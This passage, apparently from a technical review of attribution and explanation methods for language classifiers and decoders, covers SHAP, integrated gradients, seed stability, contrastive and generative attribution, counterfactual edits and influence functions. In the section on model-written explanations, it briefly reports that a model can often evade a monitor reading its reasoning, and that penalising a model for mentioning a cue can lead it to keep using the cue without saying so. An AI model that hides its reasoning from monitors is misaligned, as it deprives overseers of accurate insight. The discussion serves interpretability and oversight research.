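No one appears to have repeated the full protocol on a current decoder. The BERT recommendation may not carry over, because the plain gradient did poorly on Llama 3 in Arras and colleagues' subject-verb test. Bastings and colleagues also warn that models of a different size or design may give different results. Their protocol would work on a Llama classifier fine-tuned with adapters, so a developer could run it before relying on any one method.

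The protocol's results are less general than they look. A planted token completely determines the label, while the rating in a real review is one cue among others, such as the words "bored" and "masterpiece". The results therefore show which methods can find a decisive cue, but not which can rank several weaker ones. The protocol also tests only shortcuts that consist of particular tokens. If a model relies on how many words two sentences share, there is no single token for a method to highlight. Finally, each result comes from a single trained model.

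### When two methods agree

A developer without a planted shortcut might run several methods and trust whatever they agree on. Sarpong and Commey report that in a large comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Any agreement may therefore look like strong evidence.

However, Sarpong and Commey list several methods that must give the same answer under certain conditions. On a network with simple activation functions and no biases, the standard rule for layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input. One version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the difference between the input and the reference shrinks. Agreement in these cases follows from the methods' formulas, so it adds no evidence about the model.

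The planted shortcuts show how two methods can agree on a wrong answer. On BERT, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero vectors had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings, and that precision was never above 0.59. On SST-2 with a single planted token, both missed the token that decided the label in 71% of cases. In those cases, a developer who used one method to check the other would have become more confident in a wrong attribution.

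Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that often go unreported: what it means for a word to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow from it, how to sample altered texts, and what quantity to conserve while passing relevance back. For example, leave-one-out can give a word a score of 0 while Shapley values give it 1/2, and each score is correct under its method's definition. But if two methods are both supposed to rank the deciding token first, and they rank different tokens first, at least one has failed.

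### What a complete attribution leaves open

SHAP and integrated gradients are appealing in large part because they have mathematical guarantees. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these guarantees do not help people predict how the output would respond if a feature changed, although people often use attributions for this.

The first is completeness, with the output averaged over the baseline inputs if there are several. The second is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

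A complete attribution method can give a feature a positive score even when raising that feature slightly would lower the output. Let $f$ be a function of one number with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the input. Because there is only one feature, a complete method must give it a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, whatever the function's slope at 1. That slope could be +5, or it could be −5 if the function rose above 1 earlier and is falling back. Someone who takes a positive score to mean "raising this input would raise the output" would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

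The theorem extends this to models with many features. If a model depends on only one of its features, then by linearity that feature's score is the same as for a function of one number. By completeness, the score equals the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline. We can give that average any value by changing the function away from the input while keeping it the same near the input. So for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

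Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model behaves in one way or another near an input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

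Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The theorem assumes that the model class can represent piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can, and that some of the baseline lies outside the region in question.

A worst case can be too rare to matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the functions. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, none of which was text. They tested how well each method could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded noticeably to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular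 data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

Words are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few possible values, and a position in a review can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. The partly masked reviews used to compute a SHAP value contain either the "3" or a mask, never a "4" or an "8", so the score for "3" doesn't show what another rating would do. It can still describe how the "3" compares with a mask. In the one-number example, 1 correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline.

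The paper recommends defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a different rating would change the label, a developer can replace the "3" with every other whole number from 0 to 10 and compare the logits. This takes ten extra model calls, compared with thousands for exact Shapley values. It also measures the rating's effect directly instead of inferring it from a score that is defined differently. However, someone has to think of testing the rating first. An attribution can suggest what to test, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers, even when it is not reliable enough to settle the answer.

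### Rankings that change with the random seed

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds usually produces two slightly different classifiers. The seed determines the order of the training examples, which neurons training temporarily switches off, and the starting weights of the new output layer. The two classifiers may be equally accurate but rely on different words.

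*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order of a model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This differs from completeness in SHAP, which concerns the sum of the scores.

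To prove this, suppose one training run produces a classifier that gives "bored" a higher attribution than "nowhere", and another run produces the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the words first, say "bored". If the ranking is also stable, it puts "bored" first for both classifiers, which is unfaithful to the second. Caraker and colleagues verified the argument in the proof-checking language Lean. This result differs from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

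Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features, but the features must also be similarly important. In medical data on breast tumours, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree-based models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, did so in only 2%. Of 77 public datasets, most of them tabular, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order changed more than 10% of the time.

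Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting near-equal features as ties. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce. Someone whose application was rejected by one model needs to know what that model used, and the average could be wrong about it. An explanation of a single saved checkpoint doesn't need to be stable across seeds, and the theorem allows a ranking of its features that is both faithful and complete.

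Their evidence on language models is thin. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five seeds and ranked the tokens by how much attention they received. For 14.5% of adjacent token pairs, the order changed between models more than a tenth of the time, and "not" and "bad" were one such pair. With only five models, one model that disagrees is enough to pass that threshold. Across whole sentences, the token rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, so the five models mostly agreed.

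Caraker and colleagues found far more instability, in 88% of pairs, after adding random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights, but the noise was roughly twenty times as large as the changes that fine-tuning makes. Attention is also a doubtful measure of importance. They present these results as suggestive and do not claim that their theorem extends to attention in Transformers.

Larger experiments have used a better attribution method. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts, and selected models whose accuracy did not differ significantly. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, applied this design to several tasks, with 200 models for each. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation,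 which always gives the same scores for the same model and text. They correlated each model's scores with the average scores of the other models, so 1 means perfect agreement.

Their simplest task used ten-word English sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Agreement among 100 RoBERTa models was close to 1, and only the name received a high score, so the method passed this small planted-shortcut test. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered agreement slightly, although the name still determined the label. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the models pick up weak relations between other words, which then appear in the scores.

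Agreement fell much further when a class had no word of its own. In another version of the task, the first class still contained "John", but a random word replaced "James" in the second. The models again classified every sentence correctly, but agreement for the second class dropped to about 0.7. Sentences now belonged to that class because "John" was missing. A token attribution can only score words that are present, so it has to spread the relevance over words that did not determine the label. The scores still followed a somewhat similar pattern across models, with higher values near the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Attributions from different models can therefore correlate at 0.7 even when none of them can show the real reason for the label.

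This limit applies to ordinary classifiers too. If a sentiment model labels a flat, factual review "negative" because it contains no praise, a heatmap will still highlight some of the words that are there.

Loncour and colleagues compared two classifiers on real texts, one separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and the other separating French news reports from opinion pieces. Stability differed significantly between the two tasks, and between the two classes of news article. They think vocabulary is the main reason, since the abstracts contain words that clearly belong to one field, while recognising an opinion piece depends more on how words relate. The texts also differed in language and length, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

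This variation doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because faithful explanations of two classifiers should differ if the classifiers use different words. But when an estimator draws random samples, some of the difference may come from the estimator. Caraker and colleagues separated the two sources on the tumour data by explaining one small neural network 20 times with different random reference samples. Only 11% of feature pairs changed order noticeably, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. The same control is easy to run on a fine-tuned language model, and it matters more there because Kernel SHAP's rankings varied so much between runs on a single BERT.

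*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) proposes supplementing the comparison between seeds with a random-weights check that randomizes only the classification layers on top of a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa. If a method's explanations barely change, their stability across seeds is not evidence that they are faithful.

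## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

A classifier makes one prediction, so there is one output to explain. A decoder makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Anyone explaining the resulting answer has to choose which token or passage to explain, whether the model's earlier words can receive credit, and how to combine the scores from different steps.

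These choices can determine whether an explanation finds the word that mattered. Suppose developers fine-tune a decoder to describe a review's rating as "low" or "high" and then give the sentiment label. For "The cast looks bored and the plot goes nowhere. 3 out of 10." it answers "low, negative". Suppose also that its first word depends only on the "3", and the label depends only on that first word. The probability of "low" is 0.90, and masking the "3" reduces it to 0.20. The probability of "negative" is 0.95 after "low" and 0.05 after "high".

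| Question | What stays fixed | Probability with the "3" | Probability with the "3" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "negative", given that the model had written "low"? | The word "low" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Why "low"? | Nothing | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Would a new answer still end in "negative"? | Nothing | 0.86 | 0.23 |

The last row adds the probabilities of both ways of reaching the label, so the intact review gets 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The "3" is the only word in the review that affects the answer, but any method that explains "negative" while leaving "low" in place gives the "3" a score of zero.

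Scoring the whole answer, usually by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, helps only partly. Masking the "3" lowers the log-probability of "low" by 1.5 and leaves that of "negative" unchanged, so the "3" gets credit for "low" but none for the label. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes long and short answers comparable but doesn't change how the prompt's words rank.

### Five things to report

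*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the person reporting them states five things. The right-hand column gives these for the first question above.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The score | Log-probability of "negative" |
| What is held fixed | The generated word "low" |
| The output | The token "negative" |
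| The generation process | One token at a time, from left to right |
| The features that can receive credit | The words of the review |

A fixed word stays in the input, but the method neither alters it nor gives it a score.

Nguyen is mainly concerned with an error that the paper calls the self-attribution fallacy. A developer finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on it. The heatmap highlights the preceding words of the summary, and the developer concludes that the source document played no part. But those words may score highly only because they help predict the next word, so the scores are little help in finding what in the document led to the error.

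Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, an open decoder, on 120 short factual questions to measure how much attribution generated words receive. The model's own words received 29% of the total and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the earlier ranking, and about half of the top five tokens changed.

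Holding the generated words fixed avoids the fallacy, but it would not reveal the role of the "3" in our example, because the "3" still has no effect on "negative" once "low" is in place. Nguyen acknowledges that such scores measure only what the prompt contributes given the words already written.

The explanation also depends on the choice of score. When Nguyen explained the same tokens using their logit, log-probability and probability, the resulting rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

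Some choices inside the model may also need to be held constant. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can suddenly switch blocks, causing a jump in the output that the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from its correct value by a median of 47%. Keeping the router's original choices reduced this error to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since they beat random orders on 91% of tokens in a deletion test.

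Nguyen also proposes that such tests alter only the features that can receive credit, leave the fixed parts unchanged and measure the stated score. The experiments cover one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may differ for other methods or longer answers. The framework does not determine which question a developer should ask.

### Why this word and not that one?

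A single generated token can reflect several decisions at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

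Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the chosen token $y_t$ and an alternative $y_f$, called the foil. With $q$ for the model's score, the contrastive version of gradient times input is

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr)\cdot x_i$$

A word's contrastive score is its ordinary score for "barking" minus its score for "crying". If "from" scores 4.0 for "barking" and 3.9 for "crying", its contrastive score is only 0.1. If "dog" scores 1.5 and 0.2, its contrastive score is 1.3, so it ranks above "from". In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" explains why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" explains why it chose "barking" over "walking".

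A contrast also removes one ambiguity that Nguyen found. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so the difference between two tokens' scores stays the same. Arras and colleagues already used such a contrast in their subject-verb test, where they explained "are" against "is".

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo with pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They used simple rules to find the word that determines the correct form, here "Katherine". Overall, contrastive scores matched these words better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. Like the subject-verb test, this test assumes the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to.

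Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had favoured the wrong word, the contrastive version raised their accuracy from 48.3% to 52.3%, still close to the 50% expected by chance.

Someone also has to choose the foil, and a different foil can give a different explanation. Contrastive explanations suit a question about one word, but a reader who wants to know which parts of an article led to a whole summary has no obvious foil to choose.

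### Scoring the sentences of a long document

LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, but many commercial models return only text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduce MExGen, which turns the output into a number with a function they call a scalarizer. If the model's logits are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer $y$, which has $\ell$ tokens:

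$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model's token probabilities are not available, MExGen has the model write a new answer to each altered input and measures how similar it is to the original answer. One measure, BERTScore, compares the two texts using BERT's representations of their words.

The two kinds of scalarizer measure different things. The log-probability holds the original answer fixed, so it would miss the effect of the "3" on "negative". A similarity score would detect it, because the model could now write "high, positive". But similarity depends on wording as well as meaning. For example, a diagram in the version that Monteiro Paes and colleagues published in 2025 uses the question of where Beyoncé was born. Deleting "and raised" from the source changes the answer from "She was born and raised in Houston" to "She was born in Houston",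 and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, although both answers name the same city.

To handle long documents, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, makes about five or ten altered texts per unit, each with only a few units removed. At ten per unit, an article of 40 sentences takes 400 model calls. Splitting three of the sentences into eight phrases each gives 61 units, which take another 610 calls.

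These savings can hide the importance of a repeated fact. Suppose three sentences of the article state the same fact and C-LIME never removes more than two units at once. The summary keeps the fact every time, so all three sentences may score close to zero, and MExGen would then not split any of them further.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with the SHAP library's Partition explainer. They altered the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Larger changes are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable. L-SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes only neighbouring units together.

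| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

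C-LIME beat the Partition explainer in every row, by a wide margin on DistilBART and a small one elsewhere. The paper's claim that C-LIME consistently outperforms all the other methods is too strong, because L-SHAP did better in the third row. All three models have a separate encoder that reads the input, so the results may not carry over to decoder-only models such as Llama.

The comparison evaluates each explanation with the scalarizer used to produce it, so a good result shows that the scores predict how altered texts change that scalarizer's output. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people judged BERTScore explanations faithful than log-probability ones, a difference the automated tests had not shown. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the survey measures perceived rather than actual faithfulness.

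### Tracing influence through generated words

None of these methods shows the route from the "3" to the label. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover such routes with a method called CAGE. For each generated token, CAGE uses any chosen attribution method to score all earlier tokens, including those the model wrote. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated token's incoming scores sum to 1.

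Suppose "low" gets 0.8 from the "3" and 0.2 from "bored", while "negative" gets 0.9 from "low" and 0.1 from "bored". The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, counts only direct links from the prompt, so for "negative" it gives "bored" 0.1 and the "3" nothing. CAGE multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths. The "3" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "bored" gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

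If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct scores, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here $A^2$ covers paths through one generated token, $A^3$ covers paths through two, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using five underlying attribution methods and scoring whole sentences. In the deletion tests, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked how far the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

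The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which uses maths word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. This test counts a real sentence as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get from an equal split among the real sentences. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons.

However, an explanation that gives every sentence the same score can pass this test. With three real sentences and two fillers, each sentence gets 20%, which falls within the accepted range of 17% to 50%. Coverage is then a perfect 1, while CAGE's best result was 0.635. Spreading credit evenly raises the score, and following more paths may spread credit more evenly whether or not the paths are real.

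The deletion tests are better evidence, but their inputs are full of end-of-text tokens, unlike normal prompts. They also measure the probability of the original output, so they can't show whether the model would reach a different answer if it started again.

Multiplying scores along a path can also credit a word that made no difference to the result. Suppose the model would have written "poor" instead of "low" without the "3", and either word leads to "negative". CAGE gives the "3" a high score because the "3" affects "low" and "low" affects "negative", but removing the "3" would not change the label. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. A developer can use the graph to find a candidate path, then test it by changing the "3" and letting the model answer again.

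### Explanations that the model writes

Developers can also have the model explain its answer in prose, for example by fine-tuning it on explanations written by people. In e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset, annotators wrote explanations for examples of natural language inference. A model trained on such examples learns to write what an annotator would have written, but the training doesn't compare this text with how the model reached its label. A classifier that reads only the "3" could therefore learn to write "negative, because the plot goes nowhere", which is a plausible but false account of how it chose the label.

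A decoder predicts each token only from earlier ones, so an explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the label can influence it but might not, since the model may already favour "negative" when it starts to write.

Written reasoning is both an output of the model and an input to its answer, so it needs two tests. One can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by keeping the review and replacing the reasoning with "the reviewer loved the plot". If the model still answers "negative", it probably did not rely on the reasoning. One can then test whether the reasoning omits a cause of the answer by changing the rating in the review from "3" to "8" and letting the model start again. If the label flips and neither version of the reasoning mentions the rating, the reasoning has omitted a cause. The first test has the usual weakness of altered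 inputs, because the model might never have written the replacement itself.

Randl and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested two kinds of written explanation. When a model picked out the words that supposedly mattered to its prediction, its selection amounted to a guess based on its training data. When a model rewrote the input to change its prediction, the prediction did not always change. They addressed this by generating several rewrites and running the model on each to see which ones changed the prediction. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also found such rewrites unreliable and warned that they can mislead.

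Training can make written explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models further on example self-explanations. Faithfulness improved on every classification task and in all three styles of explanation they tried. Training on one style also helped with the others, and there were signs of improvement on tasks outside the training data. Since faithfulness can differ between checkpoints of the same model, developers would need to test it again after any further fine-tuning.

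Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions the rating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer relying on the rating, or by relying on it without mentioning it. A developer who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened. Changing the "3" to "8" and letting the model answer again would show whether the rating still affects the answer.

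In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about how the model solves a hard problem, where it needs the reasoning to reach the answer, than about how it does an easy task such as labelling a film review.

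## What do altered inputs and training examples explain that highlighted words do not?

Someone who suspects that the number in a review affects the model's prediction can test this by changing the "3" to an "8" and running the model again. Without a specific suspicion, they can use software to search for small edits that flip the prediction. Such an edit shows how the text would have to differ for the label to change, which a heatmap can't show. Other methods trace predictions back to training examples to find where the classifier learned to respond that way, which the edit doesn't show.

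### Searching for a small edit

MiCE, which Ross and colleagues used to expose ratings in film reviews, first trains an editor, a T5 model that fills gaps in text. For each training review, MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to rank the tokens by their effect on the label's logit. It then masks the top 20% to 55%, puts the label before the text and trains the editor to restore the missing words, so the editor learns which words go with each label.

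To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the highest-ranked tokens of the new review but writes the opposite label in front. If it masks "bored" and "3" in our review and writes "positive", the editor might fill the gaps with "inspired" and "8". MiCE uses binary search to find a low masking percentage that still flips the label, sampling 15 versions at each percentage it tries and running the classifier on them. If no version flips the label, MiCE keeps the best three and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

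MiCE flipped the predicted label of all 5,000 IMDB reviews in the test by changing 17% to 19% of the words on average. The edits were about twice as large when the editor had not learned the labels. On multiple-choice reading questions, MiCE flipped 92% to 95% of the answers but had to change about a third of the words.

The edits are small but not strictly minimal, because MiCE doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough to change the answer. In one reading passage, a nervous passenger called Mark thanks the pilot for "those two trips", joking that the flight was his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had flown twice. MiCE changed "two trips" to "tricks" and the answer became "only once", which suggests the model had taken the joke literally. The same edit also replaced "answered" with "said", which probably made no difference.

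### What one edit establishes

A toy classifier scores "bored", "nowhere" and "3" at −1 each, "inspired" and "gripping" at +1 each, and "8" at +3. It labels a review "positive" if the review's total score is above zero.

| Change to the review | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | Negative |
| "bored" to "inspired" and "3" to "8" | +3 | Positive |
| "bored" to "inspired" only | −1 | Negative |
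| "3" to "8" only | +1 | Positive |
| Rating deleted | −2 | Negative |
| "bored" to "inspired" and "goes nowhere" to "is gripping" | +1 | Positive |

If MiCE returns the edit in the second row, we know that its two changes together are enough to flip this review's label. Undoing each change separately shows that the new rating was enough by itself and the new adjective was not. The edit in the last row flips the label without changing the rating, so the rating isn't the only thing that affects the label.

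Replacing "3" with "8" also combines two changes, removing evidence for "negative" and adding evidence for "positive". Deleting the "3" tests the removal alone. The prediction stays negative, so the flip depended on the "8". Leave-one-out would give "bored", "nowhere" and "3" equal scores here, and no heatmap of the original review could show that an "8" outweighs both criticisms.

People and automated editors can flip the same prediction with different edits. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people on 76 reviews where the human edits also flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. The people were trying to change the review's true sentiment, while MiCE only had to change the prediction.

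### Edits that leave the label alone

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences so that it could produce variations of any sentence. A user can request a type of change, such as a negation, and mark where it should go. The classifier labels the variations only after they are written, so the user also sees changes that should have altered the label but didn't.

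For example, a model that detects duplicate questions labeled "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, but changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" didn't change the label, even though SHAP gave that phrase a high score. The SHAP scores may still be correct, since they compare each word only with a mask, not with other words.

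Wu and colleagues showed SHAP explanations to 13 graduate students, who also tried about six edits of their own per example. The students then predicted the model's output on further edits. They were wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, on edits that Polyjuice had selected because they contradicted the SHAP scores. Because of this selection, the error rate shows how badly a heatmap can mislead people but not how often that happens.

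Making many edits can reveal a general pattern. Wu and colleagues negated sentences in 895 inference examples that a RoBERTa model had correctly labelled "neutral". Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word like "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of the new predictions were correct, so these percentages can help locate errors but don't measure how common they are.

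*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice generates its edits without the classifier, which only filters them afterwards. Anyone can still confirm that an edit flips the label by running the classifier on it. But if none of Polyjuice's edits flips the label, that is weak evidence that no small edit would.

### From a prediction back to the training data

To find out whether a training review taught the classifier to rely on ratings, one could remove that review, fine-tune again and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 10,000 reviews would take 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a single trained model to estimate how removing a training example would change the predictions.

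Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with weights $\theta$. The loss is low when the model gives the right label a high probability. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and the gradient at a minimum is zero:

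$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Let $\Delta$ be the shift from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient of $R$ was zero before the shift, so afterwards it is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Substituting this and ignoring terms much smaller than $\epsilon$ gives

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

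The gradient of $z$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the shift small where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights there would hurt the fit to the other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat.

Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient for the test review gives the estimated change in that review's loss:

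$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is the weights after retraining without $z$. A positive result means removing $z$ would raise the loss, so $z$ supported the prediction. To explain a prediction that may be wrong, one computes the test loss for the label the model chose.

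Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian with a method called TracIn. One training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$. This lowers the test loss by approximately $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)$$

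### A classifier with two weights

Suppose developers train a classifier with two weights on 100 reviews and save an early and a final checkpoint. The step size is 0.1 at both. The test review's gradient is (1, 3) at the early checkpoint and (2, 1) at the final one. The Hessian at the final checkpoint is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 2.

| Training review | Early gradient | Final gradient | TracIn | Estimated rise in test loss if removed |
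|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| C | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.015 |

For A, the dot products are 1 and 4, so TracIn gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. The influence function gives (2 × 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 2 × 0) / 100 = 0.010. Both methods rank B first, but they rank A and C differently.

At the final checkpoint alone, the dot product for C is −1, which suggests that C works against the prediction. TracIn gives C a positive score because C helped earlier in training. The influence function also gives C a positive score, because the loss is nearly flat in the second direction, where the gradients of C and the test review have the same sign.

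TracIn estimates how much training on an example lowered the test loss, while influence functions estimate how the loss would change if the model were trained without that example. If the training data contains two copies of a review, removing one may change almost nothing because the other remains. Pruthi and colleagues argue that this makes removal the worse measure, since the copies may matter a great deal together, but someone deciding whether to delete one copy still needs to know the effect of removing it. Leave-one-out has the same problem with words when either "bored" or "nowhere" is enough to produce the prediction.

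Neither derivation quite fits a fine-tuned Transformer. Ideal TracIn divides the entire fall in test loss among the training examples, but only if training uses one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption and that of plain gradient descent unrealistic, because developers train on batches and usually use more complicated updates. The practical version also misses whatever happened between checkpoints.

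Influence functions assume that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Fine-tuning usually stops before reaching a minimum, and a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian or a similar matrix. Barez and colleagues explain that one such version estimates how the model's parameters would change if $z$ counted more in training, but the parameters also had to stay close to their present values and preserve the model's other predictions. This differs from the effect of deleting $z$ and retraining from the start.

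### Word overlap in a fine-tuned BERT

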